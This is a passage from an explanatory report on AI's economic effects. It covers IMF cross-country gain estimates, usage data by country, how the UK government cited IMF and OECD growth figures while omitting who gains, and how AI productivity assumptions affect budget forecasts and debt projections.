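| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 0.73 | +1.6% | +4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 0.68 | +1.5% | +4.4% |
| China | 16.8% | 0.64 | +1.2% | +3.5% |
| Emerging markets: Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 7.1% | 0.50 | +1.1% | +3.2% |
| Emerging markets: Asia, Russia and others | 8.5% | 0.50 | +1.0% | +3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 0.35 | +0.9% | +2.7% |
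| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 0.35 | +0.7% | +2.2% |

World output rises by 1.3 per cent in the low case and nearly 4 per cent in the high case. Poor countries hardly affect these totals. The last two groups, mainly low-income countries, produce 7 per cent of world GDP. If they gained nothing, the world gain in the high case would be about 0.16 percentage points smaller.

Much of the inequality in these results comes from the formula. Weighting the paper's sector figures by output gives an exposure of about 0.66 for the United States and 0.39 for low-income countries. Multiplying exposure by preparedness reduces the TFP gain in low-income countries to a little over a quarter of the American gain. Investment, trade and exchange rates then narrow the gap, so output in low-income countries rises by half as much as in the United States. But nobody has shown that a country with half the preparedness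 score gets half the benefit. Cerutti and colleagues describe their results as suggestive scenarios.

The resulting divergence is also modest. In the high case, AI leaves output in low-income countries 2.6 per cent lower relative to American output than it would otherwise have been. A poor country that normally grows two percentage points faster than the United States would make up that difference in a little over a year.

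The gap widens if poorer countries have less access to the technology. When Cerutti and colleagues halve access for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, output gains there fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. If these countries instead become as prepared as the best-prepared country in their group, the gap narrows but does not close, because their industries are still less exposed to AI.

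China's result depends on how the model measures exposure. China is well prepared for AI but has a large manufacturing sector, where relatively few jobs are exposed. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may miss gains from smarter robots and machines, because it counts only what AI can do in people's jobs.

The 2025 figures are much lower than the 2024 ones at the upper end. A world gain of 1.3 to 4 per cent over ten years is about 0.1 to 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 0.1 to 0.8 before. The gain for "other advanced economies", which include Britain, is about 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 in the earlier British estimate. Both papers draw on the same British simulations, but Cerutti and colleagues carry over only the TFP gain. Their model therefore leaves out the investment that follows in the household model when AI shifts tasks from workers to capital.

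Their model also has no foreign ownership, so all profits stay in the country where firms earn them. It does not divide the gains within countries either.

### Late adopters and the cost of capital

In the 2025 model, all countries gain, though some gain less. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that poorer economies may grow more slowly at first. In their model, advanced economies adopt AI early and benefit immediately. Emerging and developing economies adopt it later, but the cost of capital rises before they adopt it. A factory with no use yet for AI still has to pay more for a loan, so it invests less. Che and colleagues regard the divergence as temporary but possibly long-lasting, and find that reforms to education and productivity bring adoption forward.

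How long less productive countries take to catch up may depend on their workers' skills. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) examines how countries have moved between productivity levels. At past rates, a country in the lowest group would need about 65 years to leave it if its workforce's skills and education are below a certain threshold, but about 25 years if they are above it. Countries have narrowed gaps in schooling and capital more easily than gaps in productivity, which suggests that access to a technology is not enough to catch up. The estimates in years are based on earlier decades, so they show how slow progress has been but do not predict how AI will change it.

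The IMF has also collected expert opinion on faster change. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report on a December 2025 workshop where about 50 participants discussed a future in which AI can do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They expected cities with innovation hubs to attract capital and talent, while regions with weak digital and energy networks fell further behind. They also thought robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poorer ones of the export industries through which others have developed. Migration from poorer to richer countries would probably decline as rich countries needed fewer workers, so people in places that lose out would have fewer chances to leave. These are judgements about a scenario, and the participants had no regional measurements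 to support them.

### Countries that sell AI equipment

The clearest national gains in 2026 have gone to countries that make AI hardware. According to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026), first-quarter growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of global growth by October, down from 54 countries in April. War in the Middle East contributed to this narrowing by raising energy prices. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) notes that energy importers with little connection to the technology industry, including many low-income countries, face the hardest conditions.

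This growth comes from selling chips and computers, so it is weak evidence about who will gain from using them. It could also fade sooner than the gains from using them, since the IMF's forecasts assume that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. South Korea's growth in early 2026 is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect on productivity.

### Where people use AI

Usage data show a much wider gap between countries than the IMF's preparedness index does. Anthropic divides each country's share of the use of its model Claude by the country's share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use is proportional to population. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* gave Singapore a score of 4.6 and Canada 2.9. India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20, according to the technology news site Dataconomy. Canada is about twice as prepared as Nigeria on the IMF's index, but working-age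 Canadians used Claude more than 14 times as much per person as working-age Nigerians. If adoption stayed that unequal, the IMF's formula would greatly understate the gap in gains. But Claude is only one product, and a country where people prefer its competitors will appear to use less AI than it does.

The gap between countries has been growing while the gap between American states has been shrinking. Anthropic (2026) reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of the total, adjusted for population, up from 45 per cent. This change happened between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the news site PPC Land. Over the same period, the share of the ten US states with the highest use fell from 40 to 38 per cent.

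The highest scores within the United States in September 2025 were 3.82 in Washington, D.C., and 3.78 in Utah, so people there used Claude nearly four times as much as would be expected from their share of the population. If the 38 per cent is also adjusted for population, average use per person in the top ten states is now about 2.5 times that in the others. In January 2026, Anthropic found that the mix of occupations in a state's workforce played a key role in the differences between states, whereas income per head explained much of the difference between countries. However, the states with the highest use are not those where Anthropic found that coding dominates.

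Using AI does not necessarily raise productivity. Conversations about sports results and company accounts both count as use, and Anthropic found that personal questions about sports, shopping and home maintenance had become more common. Some of the convergence in use between states may come from such questions, which add little or nothing to measured output.

According to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025), people in richer countries mainly use Claude to assist their work, while those in lower-income countries more often hand it whole tasks. In the American payroll data, young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over. If the same pattern holds across countries, AI could displace more workers per hour of use in poorer ones, but Anthropic's researchers consider it too early to draw conclusions about jobs.

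### How AI could help places that lag

The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, sees AI as a threat to the progress poorer countries have made since 2000 in catching up with richer ones. The workplace experiments give some reason to expect AI to help them catch up instead, because the least skilled workers usually gained most. A district with few doctors or engineers might likewise benefit more from an AI adviser than a city with many. Imam and Temple argue that AI could help less capable economies catch up if it makes learning and adopting new methods cheaper there, but could reinforce existing gaps if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms.

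Poorer countries have sometimes skipped a stage of technology. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send, save and borrow money by mobile phone. It reached rural areas that had never had a bank branch, and mobile payments spread faster in Kenya than in rich countries. Low-cost AI models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could make something similar possible. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some advanced models has fallen by more than 99 per cent. But M-Pesa worked on simple phones, while AI needs a reliable internet connection and people who can judge its answers.

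Gains that arrive later may also last longer. UzDaily's *Asia AI Divide* describes Asian Development Bank simulations in which AI adds 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points to growth in the developed economies of Asia and the Pacific by 2030, falling to 0.5 to 1.5 points by 2040. In the region's developing economies, AI adds about 0.2 to 1.8 points, but the effect lasts longer. A forecast that ended in 2030 would miss part of the developing economies' gain.

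Some of the benefit also reaches other countries through trade. In the model of Cerutti and colleagues, AI makes American services such as education and health care cheaper to provide, and the dollar loses value in real terms, most against the currencies of poorer countries. This makes American goods cheaper in those countries, but their exporters find it harder to compete.

Starr (2026), in *AI boon uneven for emerging markets*, reports that the Bank for International Settlements found large differences in emerging economies' likely short-term gains from AI. The IMF's group averages hide such differences. Its Asian emerging markets have an average preparedness of 0.50, but Malaysia scores 0.63 and Pakistan 0.37. If both countries were equally exposed to AI, the IMF's formula would give Malaysia a gain in total factor productivity 70 per cent larger than Pakistan's.

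## How AI growth estimates are cited in government strategies

Since January 2025 the British government has quoted two estimates of what AI could add to the economy, one from the IMF and one from the OECD. The IMF's economists had also modelled how the gain would divide between high and low earners, while the OECD's had divided it by sector but not by income. The government gave no figures for income groups with either estimate, though the IMF source included them.

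### How an assumption became an estimate

The 1.5 figure comes from Cazzaniga and colleagues, who in January 2024 assumed it as the yearly productivity boost in the most favourable of their three scenarios for Britain. They took it from the lower end of the firm-level studies that Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani had discussed the year before. They also assumed that firms would adopt AI to its maximum potential, and warned that the results might depend heavily on such assumptions.

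Three months later, Li and colleagues wrote in the *World Economic Outlook* that productivity gains in Britain "are expected" to be 0.9 to 1.5 per cent a year. The range appears to restate the output gains of almost 10 and 16 per cent in two of the January scenarios. If so, its upper end is a result of the model and not the original assumption. But those scenarios differ only in the productivity boost that the economists chose, so that choice accounts for the whole difference between 0.9 and 1.5.

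The IMF itself left out some of the information about who gains between its January paper and its April text. The April text covers two of the three scenarios and omits the one in which inequality in labour income falls. It gives income effects only for the more favourable of the remaining two, in which low earners gain 2 per cent and high earners almost 14 per cent. In the other, which seems to be the source of the 0.9 per cent, low earners lose 2 per cent. Li and colleagues referred readers to the January paper for more on distribution, but someone who read only the April text could easily conclude that everybody gains across the whole range.

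They did warn of higher income inequality, and recommended that governments revisit redistribution so that people share the benefits of AI fairly and widely.

### What the first readers repeated

Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024), a news story of six short paragraphs published the same day, included the range, the warning about inequality, and the 2 and 14 per cent figures. It described the 2 and 14 per cent as rises in wages, but the IMF's figures are for total income, which includes income from capital. The mistake matters most for high earners, who own most of the capital.

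Others focused on the total. Dorrell's City AM newspaper article, *The IMF says the UK is primed to benefit from AI*, called the possible 16 per cent increase in the size of the economy "enormous" and urged politicians of all parties to support policies that would secure it. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, a think tank's advice to a new government, cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. The IMF had written "productivity" rather than "growth", but "growth" fits the model's output figures rather better. The institute also said the gain depended on the rest of the economy matching the businesses that lead in using AI, and called the timing highly uncertain.

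### The announcement of January 2025

On 13 January 2025 the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 50 recommendations written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the chapter on the economic case, Clifford argued that AI could be the government's most powerful means of achieving growth, but he did not estimate the size of the gain.

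In the press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the UK government promised more money in the pockets of working people and cited the IMF as its evidence. According to the release, productivity could rise by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain fully embraced AI, with gains worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

The government did not name the IMF publication it used. The April 2024 *World Economic Outlook* is the likely source because its range for Britain has the same upper end.

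The government kept the condition that Britain must fully adopt AI, and wrote "as much as", which marks 1.5 as an upper limit. In notes at the end, it added that the effect would depend on how AI developed and spread, and might come gradually. It left out the 0.9 per cent, the warning about inequality and the split between high and low earners.

The government quoted only the upper end of the range. In the scenario behind that figure, every income group gains, which is consistent with the promise to working people, but the gains differ greatly. At the IMF's percentages, someone with an income of £20,000 would eventually have £400 more a year, and someone with £100,000 would have almost £14,000 more. The promise would be harder to defend at 0.9 per cent, because low earners end up with less in that scenario.

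Cazzaniga and colleagues left taxes and benefits unchanged in their simulations and noted that governments could alter the outcome by changing them. Ministers have more control over how the gain is divided than over how productive AI turns out to be, so they had a practical reason to quote the estimated split.

Their paper also had evidence about which British workers would find the change hardest. Graduates had moved more easily than others from jobs AI might replace to jobs it is likely to enhance. Workers aged 55 and over who lost a job were less likely than younger ones to be in work a year later. These findings come from records of past job changes, so they are less speculative than the income forecasts.

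The government made other promises about who would benefit. In *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the government wanted "a faster, fairer economy". In the press release, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised better living standards in every part of the country. The release also lists commitments from three companies to 13,250 jobs, but most are temporary. Its notes attribute more than 10,000 construction jobs, spread over a decade, and about 1,500 permanent jobs to one company's data centres.

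### What £47 billion a year could mean

In the same notes, the UK government explained that the £47 billion estimate drew on IMF figures but came from separate calculations and assumptions, and was not an official IMF estimate. The government did not include the calculation, but readers can still test which calculations would produce £47 billion.

A gain of 1.5 percentage points a year can produce very different amounts of money, depending on how it is counted. The table starts from Britain's gross value added (GVA) in 2024, which was £2,568 billion. GVA differs from GDP only by some taxes and subsidies. For simplicity, AI is the only source of growth in this example.

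| Way of counting a gain of 1.5 points a year for ten years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average amount by which yearly output grows each year | £41 billion |
| Average yearly output above the level without AI | £222 billion |
| Output above the level without AI in the tenth year | £412 billion |
| Extra output of all ten years added together | £2,217 billion |

Only the first row is close to £47 billion. That sum is 1.5 per cent of £3,130 billion, roughly the economy's average size over ten years if GVA grows by 3.6 per cent a year, including inflation. On this reading, AI raises annual output by a further £47 billion or so each year, so by the tenth year the country would be producing about £470 billion a year more than without AI.

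Most readers would understand "£47 billion each year" differently, to mean that the country would be £47 billion better off in every year of the decade. That would be a single 1.5 per cent rise in the level of output, while the IMF estimates a rise of that size every year. If the reconstruction is right, the government made its claim sound several times smaller than it was.

### Answers in Parliament

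Ministers later cited the IMF figure when members of the House of Lords asked for the government's own assessment. In April 2025, Baroness Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about the need to invest in AI by citing productivity gains of up to 1.5 per cent a year, depending on how AI developed and spread. In July, a Treasury minister, Lord Livermore (2025), in *Business*, gave the same upper figure in reply to a question about business adoption and growth, on condition that Britain embraced AI "fully and safely".

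Qualifications were more likely to be dropped outside government. Frontier Economics' *Assessing the returns from investing in AI*, a consultancy's article on how to evaluate AI projects in public services, gives the IMF's estimate as a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, without "as much as" or "up to". The £47 billion figure follows in the next sentence, so readers would probably assume it also came from the IMF.

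By November 2025 ministers were citing a new source, the OECD. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Baroness Lloyd (2025) cited its estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, which she said was equivalent to £55 billion to £140 billion of additional GVA in 2030. She was answering a question about the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme for trying out AI products that existing regulation hinders. The OECD's range is for AI adoption in the whole economy, so it cannot be used to estimate what one scheme would contribute.

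The new amounts are larger than £47 billion, even though the growth rates behind them are lower, because they measure how much higher output would be in a single year, after six years of adoption. Dividing them by six gives about £9 billion to £23 billion of growth in output per year, which is the fairer comparison with £47 billion if the reconstruction above is correct.

*The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity*, by the consultancy BCG, estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, with gains worth £400 billion to £1 trillion over the decade. The upper growth estimates in the three forecasts fall from 1.5 points to 1.3 and then 0.8, while the advertised sums rise from £47 billion to £140 billion and then £1 trillion, so ranking the forecasts by sum reverses their order by growth estimate.

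### How DSIT calculated £55 billion to £140 billion

The government published the method for its second estimate. In DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explanation of a training programme, the department starts from the OECD's slow, medium and rapid adoption scenarios. The medium scenario works like this:

1. The share of firms using AI grows by the same percentage every year, from 5 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2034. It reaches 19.2 per cent in 2030.
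2. Adoption in 2030 is therefore 40.8 per cent of its final level (19.2 ÷ 47).
3. An additional 0.97 per cent of productivity growth a year makes productivity 10.1 per cent higher after ten years.
4. By 2030 the economy has 40.8 per cent of that gain, or 4.1 per cent.
5. The official growth forecast implies GVA of £2,840 billion in 2030, and 4.1 per cent of that is about £117 billion.

DSIT's method is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that most firms will adopt AI late in the decade. Six years of additional growth at 0.97 per cent a year would raise output by 6.0 per cent, or £169 billion, which is more than DSIT estimates.

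The second step, however, makes the estimate too high. In the OECD's formula, the gain depends on how much adoption has increased since the start. DSIT uses the level of adoption, so its formula produces 10.6 per cent of the final gain (5 ÷ 47) in 2024, before adoption has risen. The 2024 economy already includes whatever those first users gained. The last column of the table uses the increase instead, which in the medium scenario gives (19.2 − 5) ÷ (47 − 5), or 33.8 per cent of the final gain.

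| Scenario | Additional growth a year | Adoption in 2030 | Gain in 2030, DSIT's method | Gain in 2030, using the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.39% | 14.7% | £55 billion | £44 billion |
| Medium | 0.97% | 19.2% | £117 billion | £97 billion |
| Rapid | 1.27% | 22.2% | £141 billion | £120 billion |

The corrected figures are 15 to 21 per cent lower, a small difference compared with the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios. DSIT calls its estimate highly uncertain. It also risks double counting by adding the gain to an official growth forecast. Readers can find both problems because DSIT showed its working, but they could not check the £47 billion figure in the same way.

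None of the five steps involves workers, households or owners of capital, so the £117 billion could go mostly to pay or mostly to profits.

DSIT made a similar calculation for the training programme, which aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. If training makes each of them 1 per cent more productive, and the average worker produces £77,000 of GVA a year, the gain is more than £7.5 billion a year. This total depends on who receives the training, because the calculation assumes that trainees produce as much as the average worker. If they produce half as much, the gain is half as large.

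DSIT wants to direct support towards the workers who need it most. By January 2026 people had completed 1,001,147 courses, but one person can take several, and the total includes courses that the companies running them gave their own staff. DSIT does not publish figures by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity, so outsiders cannot tell how many were short introductions and how many were advanced training for data scientists, who were probably already well paid.

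### Promises about who will benefit

In the same month, the government reviewed the first year of its plan. DSIT's review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), contains no IMF or OECD forecast of economic growth. The new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that AI should work for everyone and "not just a few at the top". The government also announced a Future of Work Unit to collect evidence on AI's effects on jobs and advise when new policies are needed.

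Some measures in the review are clearly aimed at particular groups or places. The government plans AI tutoring that could reach up to 450,000 children on free school meals. It has also named five AI Growth Zones, areas where it makes data centres easier to build, and each will receive £5 million to encourage local businesses to use AI. These figures don't show whether the help would offset AI's possible effects on incomes in the same places.

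The OECD range appeared again in June 2026, in DSIT's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), this time with footnotes to the OECD paper and to DSIT's calculation. DSIT also used the OECD's sector results, noting that the five sectors with the most to gain are all in the government's industrial strategy. It used these results to decide where to encourage adoption, but they would also help to locate jobs at risk, since a sector with many tasks that AI can speed up may also have many that AI can take over.

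To address that risk for young people, DSIT is giving £20 million to an alliance of employers, trade unions and training providers that will work on entry-level jobs. It also plans AI and technology training for 400,000 pupils in the most disadvantaged schools. A new AI Economics Institute, chaired by the economist Simon Johnson, will track how AI changes jobs and growth, using data that businesses have agreed to share. The document gives no estimate of how the £55 billion to £140 billion would be divided.

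In the opening summary of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published in October, the government promised "good growth in every postcode". It reported that productivity had grown by more than 2 per cent in the previous year, but did not attribute any of this growth to AI or forecast AI's effect.

### The IMF's figures in July 2026

The IMF's *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, July 2026) cites an estimate that AI will raise British total factor productivity by 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, well above the European average and about the same as in the United States. It also shows that published estimates for advanced economies differ widely, from below 1 per cent to 35 per cent over a decade.

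The upper figure of 0.5 per cent covers only total factor productivity, while the 1.5 per cent also includes growth from more capital. In the scenario behind the 1.5 per cent, total factor productivity rises by just under 0.4 per cent a year, so the IMF has lowered its view of the technology by much less than the gap between the headline figures. A minister who replaced 1.5 with 0.5 would leave out the growth that comes from more capital, whose owners tend to be well off.

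Bellon and colleagues also report that 34 per cent of British businesses used AI in mid-2025, almost twice as many as in 2023. That figure includes light use, whereas the 5 per cent in DSIT's calculation counts only firms that use AI in their core business. DSIT accepted in June 2026 that intensive use across the economy was still some way off. In its research, 71 per cent of firms said that not having identified a use for AI was an obstacle, and 60 per cent cited a lack of skills. Full adoption, the condition attached to the 1.5 per cent in January 2025, was therefore demanding.

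Nearly two-thirds of British workers are in jobs exposed to AI, and AI is more likely to assist than replace more than half of these workers. Bellon and colleagues conclude that the risk of disruption is limited for many occupations. The same figures imply that up to three in ten workers have exposed jobs in which replacement is more likely, such as administrative and clerical work.

The paper gives its policy results as totals. It estimates that the gain in output would be two-thirds larger if Britain halved the regulatory constraints on AI and trained more people in AI skills. No section covers how this gain would be divided between income groups.

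### Where the income split disappeared

| Document | AI growth figure for Britain | What it reports about who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, January 2024 | About 1.5 points a year, as an assumption | Income changes in three scenarios |
| Li and colleagues, April 2024 | 0.9 to 1.5% a year | Income changes in the most favourable scenario |
| Bloomberg, April 2024 | 0.9 to 1.5% a year | The same changes, described as wages |
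| UK government, January 2025 | Up to 1.5 points a year; £47 billion | A promise to working people, without figures |
| DSIT, review of January 2026 | None | Aims and targeted measures |
| DSIT, explanation of January 2026 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year; £55–140 billion in 2030 | Nothing on income groups |
| DSIT, response of June 2026 | The same | Sectors with the most to gain |
| Bellon and colleagues, July 2026 | 0.1 to 0.5% a year (total factor productivity) | Exposure by type of job; no section on income groups |

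The two British estimates lack an income split for different reasons. The IMF researchers had produced figures for high and low earners, but the government left them out of its press release. Bloomberg's short article shows that one more sentence would have been enough to include them. The OECD had not modelled incomes at all. When ministers switched from the IMF estimate to the OECD's in 2025, they gained a published range with a slow scenario but lost the only figures they had on high and low earners.

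The damage can be exaggerated, because Clifford's recommendations did not rest on the 1.5 per cent figure. He argued that investing too little in AI was a much greater risk than investing too much, and that Britain would benefit from the existing technology even if progress slowed. More computing power, better access to data and faster planning decisions may be worth having whether low earners gain 2 per cent or lose 2 per cent.

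The omission matters more for decisions about tax, benefits and retraining, because the difference between those two outcomes affects how many people need help. It also matters when members of Parliament ask what the government has assessed and ministers reply with a total.

The IMF already has a model that could produce the missing figures for Britain. Emma Rockall, one of the economists who built it, also co-wrote the July 2026 paper.

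## How AI growth assumptions enter budgets

When official forecasters include a gain from AI in a budget forecast, the government expects more revenue and less borrowing, and may spend more or cut taxes. The amount of revenue depends partly on how the gain is divided between wages and profits, because governments tax them at different rates.

### From productivity to the deficit

Budget forecasters start with *potential output*, the most that an economy can sustainably produce. They turn a productivity assumption into a deficit in five steps:

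1. *Output.* An additional 0.1 percentage points of growth a year makes output about 1 per cent higher after ten years.
2. *Incomes.* The forecasters divide the additional output into wages, profits and other kinds of income.
3. *Taxes.* They apply the tax rules to each kind of income.
4. *Spending.* They estimate how benefits respond. Some benefits rise with wages and others only with prices, and fewer people qualify for help if low incomes rise.
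5. *Interest.* Existing debt becomes smaller relative to the economy, but faster growth usually raises the interest rate on new borrowing.

The second step requires an assumption about distribution, even if the forecasters simply leave the labour share unchanged.

Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), follows a similar sequence. According to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, it gives government departments its forecasts of incomes, spending, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. The departments then return a forecast for each tax and each type of spending. The OBR forecasts only as far as 2031–32, but British ministers have quoted AI gains that build up over a decade. If most firms adopt AI late in that decade, as DSIT assumed, much of the promised gain will arrive after the period the Budget covers.

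### The American assumption of a tenth of a point

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that prepares forecasts for the US Congress, included AI in its ten-year outlook of February 2026. It assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). That sector makes up about three-quarters of the economy, so the assumption equals about 0.075 points a year for the whole economy. This is close to Acemoglu's upper estimate of 0.07 and near the bottom of the range of published forecasts.

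The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that in CBO's forecast AI makes output 1 per cent higher in 2036 and partly offsets slower labour force growth. CBO also listed AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast.

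CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so the 0.1 points it assumes for AI are not meant as a minimum. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, including inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year up to 2036. That range is 2.4 points wide, 24 times the assumed effect of AI.

The assumption is also small in dollar terms. CBO's debt forecast implies a GDP of about $47 trillion in 2036, so 1 per cent of GDP is $470 billion. If the government collects its usual share of that, it gains a little over $80 billion in revenue, compared with a forecast deficit of $3.1 trillion.

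The White House expects much faster growth than CBO, averaging 3.0 per cent a year compared with CBO's 1.8 per cent, according to AEI, a think tank. Lawder and Cowan of Reuters report that officials projected 3 to 4 per cent for 2026 alone. These forecasts cover growth from all sources, so subtracting CBO's figure from them would not isolate the White House's assumption about AI. In January 2026 the president's Council of Economic Advisers credited AI-related investment with part of the growth in 2025, but building data centres adds to GDP even if nobody becomes more productive by using them.

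An article in Reason (2026) estimates that an additional percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise annual revenue by $834 billion in 2036, about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit it projects under current policies. The increase equals 10 per cent of the revenue projected in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Output would also be about 10 per cent higher after ten years of such growth, so Reason seems to assume that revenue rises in line with output.

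Even a large gain would probably not stop the debt from growing faster than the economy. *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (Ma, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CBO's director called it "probably not plausible" that growth alone could steady the debt. Doing so would take growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year, compared with the 3 per cent that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had in mind.

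CBO's February projections were still current in November, when the economist Dean Baker used them to argue against cutting spending. In *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing*, Baker (2026) reasons that spending on data centres makes sense only if productivity surges, and that official projections leave out any such surge. He treats the distribution of the gain as a separate question, but the two cannot be separated in a budget because tax receipts depend on how the gain is distributed.

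### Why the same growth can bring in less tax

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government takes 25 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income, so it collects 15 + 6 = 21. AI then raises GDP by 5 per cent. The table shows the resulting revenue at three labour shares.

| | Before AI | Labour share stays at 60% | Labour share falls to 55% | Labour share falls to 50% |
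|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Labour income | 60 | 63 | 57.75 | 52.5 |
| Capital income | 40 | 42 | 47.25 | 52.5 |
| Tax on labour | 15 | 15.75 | 14.44 | 13.13 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 6.30 | 7.09 | 7.88 |
| Total revenue | 21 | 22.05 | 21.53 | 21.00 |
| Change in revenue | – | +5% | +2.5% | 0% |

If the labour share falls to 55 per cent, the government gets only half the additional revenue it would get if the share stayed the same, and at 50 per cent it gets no additional revenue. A forecaster who predicted GDP correctly but assumed an unchanged labour share would therefore underestimate the deficit.

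The US government relies heavily on taxes on pay. In CBO's figures for 2026, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in 14.3 per cent of GDP, out of total revenue of 17.5 per cent, while corporate income tax brings in 1.3 per cent. Individual income tax also applies to dividends and gains from selling shares, so some of the 14.3 per cent comes from investments rather than pay.

Headline tax rates can mislead in the same way. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the top rate on wages, 37 per cent, with 21 per cent for company profits and 23.8 per cent for long-term capital gains, but both of the lower rates can apply to the same profit. If a company pays 21 per cent on a profit of $100 and its owner pays 23.8 per cent on the remaining $79, the government collects almost $40. Where capital income escapes tax, it is mostly because owners can postpone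 the second payment until they sell, and because pension accounts and charitable endowments hold many shares under special tax rules.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, considers the danger to revenue remote. It uses a simple model to estimate how far the labour share would have to drop before revenue fell. It expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as they did after earlier technological changes, and advises against redesigning taxes around a fall that may not happen. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will destroy the tax base, but it doesn't address the smaller worry that revenue will grow more slowly than GDP, which in the example happens with any fall in the labour share.

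Inequality among taxpayers can instead raise revenue, because a progressive income tax takes a larger share of each extra dollar from a rich person than from a poor one. In the example with a labour share of 55 per cent, revenue would still rise by the full 5 per cent if higher pay at the top lifted the average tax rate on wages from 25 to just under 26 per cent. Payroll taxes weaken this effect in the United States, because workers pay Social Security tax only on earnings up to a limit.

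### Four American scenarios for 2056

Dynan and colleagues estimate how these forces would affect federal debt over 30 years. They start from CBO's forecast that debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056, then add further productivity growth in four scenarios, leaving tax and benefit laws unchanged. The last row of the table changes the fourth scenario so that wages share in the gain.

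| Scenario | Additional TFP growth a year | Who receives the gain | Workers who lose their place | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's forecast | – | – | – | 175 |
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136 |
| 2. More inequality | 0.5 points | The richest fifth, through wages and capital | None | 126 |
| 3. Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | The richest fifth, through wages and capital | 2% | 126 |
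| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | The richest fifth, through capital only | 6% | 126 |
| 4, with gains to wages too | 1 point | The richest fifth, through wages and capital | 6% | 81 |

In the first scenario, GDP is 16 per cent higher after 30 years and debt is 39 points lower than in CBO's forecast. Most of the reduction in debt, 30 points, comes from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. The combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt accounts for another 7 points, and higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2.

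Even in the scenario where everyone supposedly gains in proportion, the budget improves largely because some people and some public services get a smaller share of the economy. Social Security, the public pension system, links a new pensioner's first benefit to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices. If AI makes wages grow faster, people who have already retired fall further behind those who still work. Spending on defence, education and transport also shrinks relative to GDP, because forecasters assume it will rise only with inflation for ten years.

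When the gain goes only to the richest fifth, debt falls by another 10 points. Dynan and colleagues tax the additional income at that group's average federal rate of 25.9 per cent, instead of the 20.6 per cent average for all households. They also account for fewer people becoming too well off to qualify for public health insurance. A finance ministry that looked only at debt would therefore prefer the second scenario to the first, although four-fifths of the population gain nothing from it.

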